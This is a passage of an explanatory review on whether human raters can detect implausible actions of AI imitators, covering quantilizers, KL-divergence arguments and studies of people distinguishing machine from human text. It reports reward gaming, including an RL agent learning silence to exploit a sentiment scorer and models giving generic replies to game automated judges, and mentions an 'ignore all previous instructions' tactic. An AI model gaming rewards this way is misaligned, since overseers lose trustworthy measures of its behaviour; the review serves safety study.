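# Can human judges detect the implausible actions of a system that imitates people?

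## Why an imitator's rare actions matter, and the case for asking people to check them

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by copying recorded behaviour. The person or population whose behaviour was recorded is the *demonstrator*, and the trained model is the *imitator*. In a given situation, the demonstrator takes each possible action with some true probability, p, and the imitator assigns that action a probability, q. Large language models start out as imitators, because they are first trained to predict text that people wrote. Some developers try to imitate human behaviour more broadly. *OdysSim* (2026) presents models for simulating human behaviour, one of which had an average benchmark score of 41.1, compared with 26.9 for the model it started from.

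Imitation is appealing for safety because a system that does what people do should cause roughly the same harm as people. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that even advanced imitators would likely not cause human extinction. But a plain imitator performs only about as well as its demonstrator, so designers often add a selection step in which the imitator proposes many actions and an optimiser picks among those that score best on some measure of success.

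However, no imitator matches its demonstrator exactly. It puts some probability on *spurious actions*, which people in the same situation would never, or almost never, take. The total probability of these actions is the *spurious mass*, ε. When ε is small, an imitator acting alone rarely takes spurious actions, but selection can make them common.

### Selecting from an imitator's proposals

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a cautious method for choosing actions called a *quantilizer*, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, ranks the actions by expected utility, and draws one at random from the top fraction f, keeping their relative probabilities. When f = 1 it behaves like its base distribution, and as f shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximiser, which always takes the best-scoring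 action. Taylor suggested human actions, weighted by their likelihood, as one possible base, and training an imitator is the natural way to get that distribution.

Taylor proved that a quantilizer that selects from a fraction f of its base distribution raises expected cost by at most a factor of 1/f, which is tenfold for f = 0.1 and a hundredfold for f = 0.01. Selection multiplies the probability of every action inside the fraction by 1/f and sets the rest to zero, so an action with base probability q ends up with at most q/f. When each action is weighted by its cost, which may be any non-negative quantity, the total is therefore at most 1/f times the expected cost of the base distribution. The bound holds even if nobody knows the costs, which is useful because a designer who could list every way an action might do harm would write the list into the utility function. Taylor also showed that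 among all rules that respect this bound for every possible cost, the quantilizer achieves the most expected utility.

The bound covers only one decision. Over two linked decisions, each with its own selection at f, the worst case grows to 1/f², and MIRI lists repeated games among the settings in which quantilizers behave poorly. The bound is also a multiple of the base distribution's cost, so it is high whenever that cost is high.

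A firm might train an imitator on the work of many bookkeepers and give it a disputed invoice, in which a supplier has billed for 40 hours when the firm ordered 30. Real bookkeepers ask for the timesheets, pay for 30 hours and query the rest, pass the matter to a manager, or leave it until Monday. The imitator proposes all of these in about the right proportions, but 1 proposal in 10,000 is spurious (ε = 0.0001). One such proposal is to change the due date to the year 2126, which would remove the invoice from the list of overdue items. The firm scores proposals by how fast they would get the dispute off that list, and it chooses among them using a quantilizer with f = 1 in 1,000.

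Out of a million proposals, 100 are spurious, and the quantilizer draws from the top 1,000. If all 100 score well enough to land in that top group, they make up 10% of it. If spurious proposals score no better than the others, their share stays at 1 in 10,000. In general, the spurious share can reach ε/f, and it can be the whole selection once f is as small as ε. Suppose that ordinary actions cost the firm nothing and each spurious one costs it £50,000. The imitator alone then has an expected cost of £5 per invoice, and the quantilizer up to £5,000. That 1,000-fold increase is exactly the most that Taylor's bound allows, and it would still be a serious problem for the firm.

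Cruder selection methods give about the same result. A commenter on *Explained Simply*, a forum introduction to quantilizers, notes that an easy way to approximate one today is to sample N actions from a language model or human imitator and keep the best. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being spurious, the chance that a sample of 1,000 contains at least one spurious action is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If spurious actions always outscore the rest, the method will select one whenever it appears in the sample.

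Whether spurious actions outscore the rest depends on the measure. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a worked case with three possible outputs, whose probabilities are 49%, 49% and 2% and whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes acceptability with an irrelevant feature that is strongest in the rare output, giving rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It ranks the two common outputs correctly but is highest for the rare output, which is the worst of the three. A quantilizer with f = 0.1 would pick the rare output 20% of the time and the best one 80%, for an average acceptability of 0.80, compared with 0.743 for the generator without any selection. At f = 0.02 it would pick the rare output every time, and the average would drop to 0.4. Selection therefore helps until f gets close to the probability of the bad output.

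*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post on building a quantilizer from a model of human actions, is pessimistic about the trade-off. Harder selection favors outputs that are less likely under the trusted distribution, and the author expects more of these to be non-human, such as the output of a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. The gain is also modest, and drawing from the top thousandth takes about a thousand samples per decision. One commenter doubts that this statistical trade-off matters much and argues that the more serious weakness is a training distribution that was never safe to begin with. In the bookkeeping example, if the base distribution were p itself, an action that no bookkeeper takes would have probability zero, and dividing by f would still give zero. The whole 10% therefore comes from the gap between q and p.

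### Why good imitation leaves the error open

An obvious remedy is to train a better imitator until ε no longer matters, but the usual training objective gives little help here. Ordinary imitation training, or behavioural cloning, makes the recorded actions as likely as possible under the imitator. As *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) sets out, this amounts to minimising a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator:

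KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a)/q(a)], summed over all actions a.

KL(p‖q) weights each action by p(a), the demonstrator's own probability. A spurious action has a p of about zero, so its own term adds almost nothing to the sum. It affects the total only because the probability the imitator gives it is taken from other actions. Suppose the bookkeeping imitator is perfect except that it spreads a total probability of 0.0001 over spurious actions and scales everything else down to make room. Then KL(p‖q) = −ln(1 − 0.0001), or about 0.0001 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit), which is a very faint training signal.

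The divergence is not symmetric. The opposite direction, KL(q‖p), is weighted by the imitator's own probabilities, and it is infinite if q puts any probability where p has none. A trainer who wanted to eliminate spurious actions would minimise this version. But *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that demonstrations are enough to estimate the divergence from expert to learner, while estimating the reverse requires access to the expert's policy, which the learner does not have.

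*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) bases an argument about AI safety on this asymmetry. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns whatever policy, or way of choosing actions, earns the most reward. Developers who apply RL to a language model often add a penalty that keeps the new, proposed policy close to the original, base model, which means keeping KL(proposed‖base) small. This does not guarantee, as developers hope, that the proposed policy also stays close to the trusted people whom the base model imitates. Good imitation ensures only that KL(trusted‖base) is small, and KL(proposed‖trusted) can be arbitrarily large even when both of the other distances are small. Similarly, a quantilizer's KL distance from its base is ln(1/f), or 6.9 nats for f = 1 in 1,000, but this does not limit its distance from p.

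The proof uses a demonstrator, whose policy is the trusted one, who faces two possible actions and never takes the second. For any tolerance δ below 1, let the base policy take the second action with probability δ/2, and let the proposed policy copy the base. The distance from proposed to base is zero and the distance from trusted to base is below δ, but the distance from proposed to trusted is infinite. The bookkeeping imitator is the case where δ = 0.0002. Despite the infinite distance, its proposed policy takes the forbidden action only once in 10,000 decisions. The example shows that staying close to the base policy does not guarantee staying close to the trusted one, though it would take an optimiser to cause the damage.

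Their Theorem 1 concerns how much room an optimiser has. It applies to an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, which means it considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator, initially gives shorter programs more weight, and updates by Bayes' rule. For any utility function and any event that has never happened before, once the event happens there is a policy that stays within a limited KL distance of the imitator and achieves nearly the highest possible utility, as predicted by the imitator's model of the world. The limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe the utility function, the event and one further number, plus a small constant. It does not depend on how safely the demonstrator behaved.

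The proof pairs every hypothesis with a twin. Suppose one hypothesis describes how bookkeepers handle invoices. Its twin describes bookkeepers who do the same until the first invoice in Icelandic krónur arrives, and then do whatever clears the overdue list fastest. If the records contain no such invoice, both hypotheses fit them equally well. The twin is less probable only because its description is longer, and the extra length is small if the event and the goal are simple to describe. So the ideal imitator must give the twin non-negligible probability, which an optimiser can exploit. More data helps very little. As the records grow, the simplest event that has yet to occur becomes more complex, but by Proposition 2 of the paper, its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

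No real system runs Solomonoff induction, and a neural network may rule out odd hypotheses that an ideal reasoner would keep. Cohen and colleagues therefore ran an experiment, now mainly of historical interest, on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model then close to the state of the art. One copy of the model played a student. An RL agent played a teacher and earned reward based on how positive an automatic sentiment scorer rated the student's replies. Instead of the usual KL penalty, the agent had a hard limit on its KL divergence from the same base model, either 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation of 256 tokens (word pieces).

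With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Once both sides had gone silent, the base model predicted more silence, so the agent used some of its budget to switch to silence at the start and almost none to continue it. It also changed from double to single line spacing to fit in more empty turns. With 10 nats, it partly did the same. GPT-3.5-turbo, as judge, preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 84.7%. Longer conversations on the same total budget did not weaken the effect, and at 20 nats they made empty replies more frequent.

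The experiment shows an optimiser turning an imitator's rare behaviour into a dominant one, but it does not confirm the whole theory. The researchers acknowledge that silence was simple, but not because it was optimal, and the theoretical argument needs that link. They also had to argue that silence was unlike the demonstrators. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and it did not seem plausible to them that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who keeps answering with silence. They did not check this by counting, and a large body of text could hold blank transcripts and unfilled templates that nobody would think of as conversations. To get from "the base model allows this" to "people do not do this", they relied on a human plausibility judgement of the kind an audit would collect.

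### An imitator that asks for help, and replies since

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with the one described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). That imitator keeps a set of the most credible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any model in the set assigns to it. Suppose the set contains two models of the bookkeeper. They assign 30% and 25% to "ask for the timesheets", so the imitator assigns it 25%. They assign 0.03% and 0% to the 2126 due date, so the imitator assigns it 0%. When the models disagree, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that it asks the demonstrator to choose.

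If the true demonstrator is among the models in the set, this pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so an action the demonstrator has zero probability of taking also gets zero from the imitator. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the demonstrator. The imitator's requests for help become rare over time. In a 2022 toy simulation of a travel agent with demanding clients, the imitator had about half a million candidate models. Over 32,768 time steps it asked for help 487 times on average, and it lost no clients in 20 runs.

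However, nobody knows how to compute it for a realistic class of models. The imitator may also have to ask too many questions. In the debate under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that introduced the idea, one commenter constructed a case in which the imitator has to ask about as many questions as there are rival hypotheses, which would be hopeless if the true hypothesis starts with a tiny prior probability. The post's defenders conceded that their proven bound was no better than this, but called the case preposterous, arguing that most wrong hypotheses in the real world fail early and together. Another commenter sketched a scheme in which the number of questions depends mainly on the ratio of malign hypotheses to the true one, though nobody in the exchange could say how large that ratio is.

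The 2024 paper later appeared in conference proceedings, with the same abstract, as *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025). Some later work bears on its constructive half. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) trains several policies on separate portions of the data and combines them by a worst-case rule that favours what they agree on. This practical method resembles the pessimistic imitator, but it learns from preferences and has no demonstrator to ask. Cohen and colleagues had already warned against relying on ensembles where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is strong reason to think the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis.

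*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) qualifies the claim that optimisation will find whatever the imitator allows. Its experiments test agents that must abandon a default tool after it fails. RL made an initially unlikely action common only when enough groups of sampled attempts contained a success. Below that threshold, the base model's habits persisted. An action with a probability of 1 in 10,000 may therefore never become common. But successes on different tasks reinforced the same mechanism, so a trick that works on every kind of invoice could reach the threshold much sooner than its rarity on any one kind suggests. The experiments cover one kind of conflict and one family of algorithms.

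In the comments on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, readers on the forum LessWrong raised a more basic objection, that the plan stops working when someone wants the system to do what its demonstrators could not. One of them would gladly reward a cure for malaria even if some of the steps were ones no person would take. This is a fair objection to any safeguard that forbids actions for being unfamiliar, including an audit by human raters. It has less force for the bookkeeper, whose employer wants ordinary competence and an accurate ledger.

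### How to score a judge

Any check of the imitator's proposals needs a measure of how well the checker tells spurious actions from things that people do, and signal detection theory supplies one. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes the basic task. A judge sees one item at a time, either a target (here, a spurious action) or a non-target (here, something that people do). The judge forms an impression of each item, such as how odd it seems, and flags the item if the strength of that impression exceeds a threshold. Impressions vary within both kinds of item, so the two distributions overlap. In the paper's example, non-targets average 0 and targets average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge flags everything above 0.5.

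| Term | Meaning in an audit | Value in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Share of spurious actions that the rater flags | 93.3% |
| False alarm rate | Share of real human actions that the rater wrongly flags | 30.9% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | Distance between the two averages, in standard deviations; zero means no discrimination | 2.0 |
| Criterion (c) | How much evidence the rater needs before flagging; negative values mean a leaning towards flagging | −0.5 |
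| Prevalence | Share of the items shown that are spurious | Free to vary: 1 in 10,000 among the bookkeeping imitator's raw proposals, up to 1 in 10 after selection |

Sensitivity is calculated from both rates: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations. For the judge in the table, this gives 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.0. The formula assumes bell-shaped distributions of equal width. If the same judge grows more cautious and flags only items above 2.0, the hit rate falls to 50% and the false alarm rate to 2.3%, but d′ stays the same. For this reason, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, warn against judging performance by the detection rate alone, since a drop may come from worse discrimination or only from a stricter criterion. Prevalence depends on the items, not the judge, but it affects how likely a flag is to be correct. At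 a prevalence of 1 in 10, about a quarter of the flags from the judge in the table would be correct; at 1 in 10,000, about 1 in 3,300 would be.

### The case for the audit

To find spurious actions, one needs to know p for the actions that the imitator proposes. Training cannot supply p because the demonstrations do not contain it, but a human rater might know it. Someone who has worked with bookkeepers can say that nobody would enter the 2126 due date, even without having seen a recorded case. One LessWrong commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* had a related hunch that strange policies which pass a token-by-token check would still look strange in a high-level summary.

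Language models could do the rating more cheaply, but they are easy to exploit if the imitator is trained on their verdicts. *OdysSim* reports this problem. Its automated judges deducted points for detected mistakes, so a model could raise its reward by giving short, generic replies that contained little to check, without coming any closer to human behaviour. Human judges may be exploitable in the same way, but an audit whose results are never used in training at least does not reward the imitator for exploiting them.

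An auditor draws proposals from the imitator, shows each one to raters along with the situation, and asks whether a person would plausibly do this. If the raters flag none as implausible, the auditor takes this as evidence that ε is small. That inference requires five premises.

1. *People can tell imitated behaviour from real behaviour.* This is a *source judgement*, an answer to "did a person or a machine produce this?" If raters have a d′ of zero, no choice of criterion will rescue the audit, and an imitator that errs once in 10,000 actions leaves even an ideal judge of single actions with very little to go on.

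2. *Plausibility judgements track how often people act that way.* A *plausibility judgement* answers a different question, "would a person plausibly do this?", and the audit treats the answer as a rough reading of p. Raters would have to find rare human actions plausible and absent ones implausible, whatever else makes an action seem sensible or odd.

3. *This skill holds for actions as well as text.* A changed due date has no prose style for a rater to go by.

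4. *People know what others do in unusual situations.* Theorem 1 places the danger after events that have never happened before, and there the raters are short of experience too.

5. *Raters see enough spurious actions and stay alert to them.* Someone who reads the bookkeeping imitator's raw proposals will meet one spurious action in 10,000 items on average, so the audit needs a very large sample and raters who are still paying attention when the one that matters comes up.

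## How often people can tell machine text from human text

The audit's first premise is that people can tell imitated behaviour from real behaviour. Researchers have tested this mostly on writing. In a typical experiment, they collect texts written by people, have a language model write others on similar topics, and ask readers to decide which are which. Each decision is called a source judgement. If a machine wrote half the texts, a reader who guesses will be right 50% of the time.

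Published accuracy rates range from 50% to almost 100%. Some of that spread comes from the models, which changed a great deal between 2019 and 2026. But in one experiment, two groups of readers judged the same 60 articles, and one group did hardly better than guessing while the other made very few mistakes. It therefore matters a good deal who an audit's raters are, and whether the knowledge that made some readers so accurate would help them.

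### Older models: GPT-2 and GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, tested whether readers could tell machine-written news articles of about 200 words from human-written ones. Readers found this harder as the models got larger, and their accuracy with GPT-3 was close to chance. The paper treats this difficulty as a possible measure of quality, because a good imitation should be hard to tell from the original.

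Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, ran a larger test with 780 evaluators from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each evaluator read five passages of a little over 100 words, all stories, local news or recipes, and rated each on a four-point scale from definitely human to definitely machine. Evaluators who saw a mix of human and GPT-2 text were right 57.9% of the time. With GPT-3, accuracy fell to 49.9%, and about two thirds of the answers were "human", although only half the texts were. Evaluators chose one of the two "definitely" options about as often with GPT-3 as with GPT-2, so their confidence did not fall with their accuracy.

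Brief training made little difference. Clark and colleagues gave each of a further 1,170 evaluators one of three kinds of training. Accuracy was 52% after written instructions on what to look for, 55% after three practice texts with answers and explanations, and 53% after three practice pairs of human and machine texts. Only the practice texts significantly improved accuracy overall, and the improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately.

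The evaluators' reasons help explain why they did so badly. In a sample of 150 comments from the untrained group, remarks about form, such as spelling or tone, were nearly twice as common as remarks about content. Some evaluators took formal language, spelling mistakes or clear writing as signs of a person, while others took the same features as signs of a machine. Many assumed that a machine could not write about human feelings. One evaluator attributed GPT-3's story about a pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son to a person, reasoning that a machine would not understand such a wish.

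Jeff Hancock's group at Stanford found about the same accuracy but a different pattern of error. About 4,600 people read profiles of the kind that people post on the dating site OkCupid, the rental site Airbnb and the freelancing site Guru.com. According to Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023), they were right 50–52% of the time. Yet they tended to agree with one another, because they mistakenly took correct grammar, first-person pronouns, mentions of family life and a chatty tone as signs of a human writer. Hiring more raters won't fix this if they all follow the same mistaken rule, since averaging only removes errors that differ from rater to rater.

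### Ordinary readers and later models

Untrained readers still do only a little better than chance. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, asked 214 participants to label 500 texts in 10 genres, half of them from people and half from language models. Of the 7,943 labels that passed a quality check, about 59% were correct. Participants were slightly biased towards answering "human", and they found structured, factual formats easier than more complex genres. Two automatic detectors reached 88% on the same material, so the texts contained evidence that the readers missed.

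Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, report an even weaker result for news. They collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 participants, who rated articles on a slider from certainly machine to certainly human. The average ratings of human and machine articles differed by only 0.04 standard deviations, well within what chance would produce. They conclude that people cannot tell the two apart, but their data are too limited to establish this. About 98% of the articles came from a machine. If participants saw them in that proportion, only about 46 judgements concerned human writing, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of 0.3 standard deviations. A difference of that size would allow an accuracy of about 56%, not far below the TURING figure.

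The news study warrants caution for two more reasons. According to the paper, every participant rated at least five articles, which would come to more than 5,000 judgements, over twice the number it reports. The study also appeared in 2026 but used six models that were all at least two years old by the end of that year, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and including small open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

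Readers may make these errors because they confuse the source of a text with its truth. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of disinformation, participants correctly attributed 58.6% of false machine-written text to a machine, but only 44.6% of truthful machine-written text, which is worse than guessing. They seem to have assumed that people wrote whatever sounded true. A rater who did the same would accept any proposal that looked reasonable, whatever its source.

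Knowing the subject does not seem to help much either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a test of 63 university lecturers on excerpts in the style of German academic theses. The lecturers correctly identified 57% of the machine excerpts and 64% of the human ones. In another study in the review, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists read answers to newspaper readers' questions about mental health and could not tell a machine's answers from an expert's. An auditor would naturally hire experts like these, who read student work or give advice for a living.

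### Readers who do much better

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) provide the strongest evidence for the premise in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They collected 150 English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words from publications such as National Geographic and the New York Times, and had a language model write a counterpart to each with the same title and subtitle and about the same length. Readers saw the articles one at a time, in five rounds of 60, and did not know that they came in pairs.

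In the first round, GPT-4o wrote the machine articles. Four readers who never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing, flagged 56.7% of the machine articles and about 52% of the human ones as machine-written, yet rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average. Five other readers, who often used language models for writing and editing, flagged 92.7% of the machine articles and 3.3% of the human ones. Sensitivity (d′) was about 0.1 for the first group and about 3.3 for the second.

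The five frequent users then judged the other four rounds, which were designed to be harder. These contained articles from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased articles from GPT-4o, articles from the reasoning model o1-Pro, and articles that o1-Pro wrote with instructions to avoid the usual signs of machine prose. Over all 300 articles, the five users' majority vote was wrong once, on an o1-Pro article judged to be human. The five received no training and were not told which answers were right.

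The first of the five people stood out only because of a nearly perfect score. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, and all four did well on the same articles. Although five people is a small group, the result is unlikely to come from one unusually gifted reader.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, wanted to know how well people can do at best, so they chose 19 students and researchers who worked on language technology and were native speakers of the languages they judged. The texts came from 16 datasets in nine languages and from 11 models, including GPT-4o. Average accuracy was 87.6% over nearly 9,000 examples, but accuracy ranged from 100% on some Italian, Russian and Arabic news to 50.7% on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and 50.1% on tweets in Arabic dialects.

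Most of these readers chose between a human text and a machine text shown side by side, which is easier than judging one text alone. Under signal detection theory, an unbiased reader is right with probability Φ(d′/√2) on pairs and Φ(d′/2) on single texts, where Φ converts standard deviations back into a proportion. An accuracy of 87.6% on pairs corresponds to a d′ of about 1.6, and the same reader would get about 79% on single texts. In the two cases where Wang and colleagues used single texts, accuracy was 50.1% for Arabic tweets and 80% for summaries of Russian academic papers. An auditor who shows raters one proposal at a time should expect accuracy closer to these single-text results.

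| Study | Judges | Machine text | Format | Accuracy | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 780 online workers, split between the two models | GPT-2 | Single passages | 57.9% | 0.4 |
| Clark and colleagues | As above | GPT-3 | Single passages | 49.9% | 0 |
| Kalashnikova and colleagues | 214 participants | Several language models | Single texts | About 59% | 0.5 |
| Russell and colleagues, first round | 4 non-experts | GPT-4o | Single articles | About 52% | 0.1 |
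| Russell and colleagues, first round | 5 frequent users | GPT-4o | Single articles | 94.7% | 3.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | 19 language-technology specialists | 11 models | Mostly pairs | 87.6% | 1.6 |

The d′ values are rough conversions from average accuracy or, for Russell and colleagues, from hit and false alarm rates. They are still useful for comparison, because raw percentages understate the gap between the specialists who judged pairs and the five frequent users.

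### Why the results differ

Experience with language models explains much of the gap, but only some kinds of experience seem to help. The non-experts in the study by Russell and colleagues included people who used language models for things other than writing, and this did not help them recognise machine text. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, likewise found no link between how often people used AI and how well they recognised its writing. The five frequent users in Russell's study closely read and corrected machine prose in their jobs or hobbies, and probably learned to recognise it that way.

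Milička and colleagues also tested whether people can learn the skill more quickly. They took passages from a large collection of Czech writing and had GPT-4o continue each one. 254 native speakers read 17 pairs of continuations, one real and one by GPT-4o, each about 100 words long. One group was told after every pair which text was which, and the other received no results until the end. Accuracy was 65.1% with feedback and 55.4% without it, and only the group with feedback improved during the session.

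Feedback also corrected false confidence. Readers without it made the most errors when they were most sure of themselves, and at the highest confidence level they were right less than half the time. A few were wrong so consistently that they must have been following a mistaken rule. One such rule was apparently to pick the more readable text as the human one. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were about eight times higher when the reader found the human text easier to read than the machine's. With feedback, they were about three times higher. This rule will fail whenever the machine writes well. *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes an experiment in which readers often preferred the machine's stories until they learned who had written them.

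These results make the failure of Clark and colleagues' training less surprising. Three practice texts are very few, and even after 17 pairs with feedback, readers reached only 65% accuracy. In the TURING study, accuracy rose by just 0.1–0.2% as participants worked through the texts.

Length also matters, because a longer text gives a reader more evidence. If every 100 words supplied independent, equally strong evidence, d′ would grow with the square root of length, and a reader with a d′ of 0.5 on 100 words would reach about 1.6 on 1,000. Real texts repeat themselves, so the gain is likely to be smaller. Length does not help readers who don't know what to look for; the four non-experts read whole articles and still did little better than guessing.

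Genre can matter more than length. In one earlier study that Wang and colleagues list, 203 people judged text from GPT-3.5-turbo and were right about 57% of news items but 78% of social media comments. Wang and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are hard to judge because models see so much of Wikipedia in training. If so, raters in an audit would find it hardest to recognise the imitator in situations that its training data covers well, and spurious actions would be more of a concern in other situations.

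Larger models are not always harder to detect. They were from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but when one Italian reader judged news from three later models, accuracy was 88% for a small model adapted to Italian, 99.7% for a much larger open one and 100% for GPT-4o. The large commercial models of 2024 wrote fluently, but in a recognisable style. Prompts can remove some of this style. When Wang and colleagues told the models how human and machine writing differed and asked for new versions, the gap closed at least partly in more than half the cases.

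### Judges who can ask questions

The Turing test gives a judge more evidence, because the judge exchanges messages with a hidden partner and can ask anything. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) gave participants five minutes with either a person or a machine. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time. They judged real people to be human more often than GPT-4.

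*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) used a stricter format, closer to Turing's own, in which the interrogator talks to a person and a machine at the same time and has to say which is the person. A total of 284 undergraduates and online workers played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. When GPT-4.5 was told to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, interrogators chose it over the real person in 73% of games, compared with 36% when it had only a minimal prompt. They chose the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in 38% of games with the minimal prompt and 56% with the same persona. They chose GPT-4o, which played without a persona, in 21% of games, no more often than ELIZA.

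Interrogators facing a machine that won 73% of its games were right 27% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They were responding to a real difference between their two partners but drew the wrong conclusion from it, as the readers of dating profiles had done. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators' knowledge of language models and how often they used chatbots had no consistent effect on their accuracy.

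Older models did much worse in the three-party format. GPT-4-Turbo failed a test that followed Turing's instructions closely and set no time limit, and Jones and Bergen put the detection rate in earlier three-party tests at over 90%. This raised the possibility that five minutes was too short, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still won at least half of its games, so extra time alone did not enable interrogators to identify it reliably.

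Interrogators' tactics seem to have mattered more. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games, and questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions. Jones and Bergen caution that the people who thought of these tricks may have been better judges anyway. But the tricks themselves may help because they push a model into situations where it has few human examples to copy.

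A rater who reads a fixed proposal has no partner to question, unlike a judge in a Turing test. If the bookkeeping imitator proposes to change a due date to 2126, the rater sees the invoice and the new date. Asking the imitator to justify the change would only produce another output to check. The studies of single written texts are therefore a better guide to what a rater could achieve, even though the Turing tests used some of the newer models.

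### What the skilled readers had learned

Russell and colleagues asked for a written explanation with every verdict. Their five experts mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of explanations, sentence structure in 35.9%, grammar and punctuation in 24.8% and originality in 23.7%. They knew that models overuse words such as "testament" and "crucial" and tend to list exactly three things and write vague, hopeful endings. One expert noticed that machine articles reuse the same invented names. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63.3% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles.

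This knowledge does not always transfer to a new model. The expert who relied most on vocabulary had never used Claude and did not know the words it uses most. This reader had caught 96.7% of GPT-4o's articles with no false alarms, but caught only 80% of Claude's, with a false alarm rate of 30%. Another expert took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and caught only 16.7% of the articles by o1-Pro and none of those it wrote to avoid detection. The majority vote stayed accurate because the five experts relied on different cues and so rarely made the same mistake.

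The experts had mostly learned the machine's habits, which is knowledge of q, but the audit needs p. Judging the source of a text depends on the ratio of q to p, since a feature points to a machine if the machine produces it much more often than people do. Suppose that 2% of human articles mention an Emily or a Sarah. GPT-4o's articles do so 63.3% of the time, about 32 times as often, so a reader would be right to treat such a name as evidence of a machine. But it is normal for a person to write about someone called Sarah. The ratio is high here because q is high, whereas for a spurious action q is tiny and the ratio is high because p is almost zero.

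Confusing the two can cause errors even in judgements about who wrote a text. Some of the human articles contained words like "delve" and "crucial", and experts mentioned vocabulary in 31% of their explanations when they wrongly flagged a human writer. In the bookkeeping example, a rater who had read thousands of the imitator's proposals might notice that it always asks for timesheets in the same words. The rater could then confidently say that a machine wrote the request, even though a good bookkeeper would also ask for the timesheets. The 2126 due date, however, appears too rarely for anyone to learn it as a habit.

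The auditor also already knows the source, because every proposal comes from the imitator. A judge that always identified the source correctly would label every proposal "machine", which would not help the auditor find the spurious ones. Such judges may soon be easy to obtain. When Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o a guidebook based on their experts' cues, it caught only 3.3% of the articles that o1-Pro had written to avoid detection. But according to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), the best closed models now match purpose-built detectors and almost never label human text as machine-written.

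The experts also used knowledge of how people write. They relied on it more with o1-Pro, noting for example that journalists are happy to repeat "says" where a model uses synonyms. Wang and colleagues' readers noticed that people give exact names, dates and places, and that machine text lacks local and religious detail. This is knowledge of p, but mostly of what people commonly do, and a person might still write a text that lacks these common features.

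A few comments come closer to what an audit would need, because they point to wording that seemed wrong for any human writer, whether or not the expert had seen a model use it before. One expert objected to wheat that "stores" a lineage, and another to penguins that "stand on their own flippers". It is hard to tell how much such judgements contributed to the experts' accuracy, because Russell and colleagues' vocabulary category covers both odd wording and words that models use often.

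The experiments also rarely tested this ability, because they used typical machine output. A model's temperature setting controls how often it picks a word other than the most probable one. Milička and colleagues set it to zero, as Russell and colleagues did for their first three rounds, so the model always picked the most probable word. Clark and colleagues used 0.7, which makes improbable words rarer than they are in the model's own distribution. Readers in these studies would hardly ever have seen an output with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

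Training raters with feedback, as Milička and colleagues did, would also be difficult because it requires a correct answer for every item. In a detection experiment, the researchers know which texts the model wrote. To train raters to spot spurious actions, an auditor would need a set of actions already known to have a p of almost zero, and the demonstrations do not identify such actions.

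## What near-chance accuracy does and does not show

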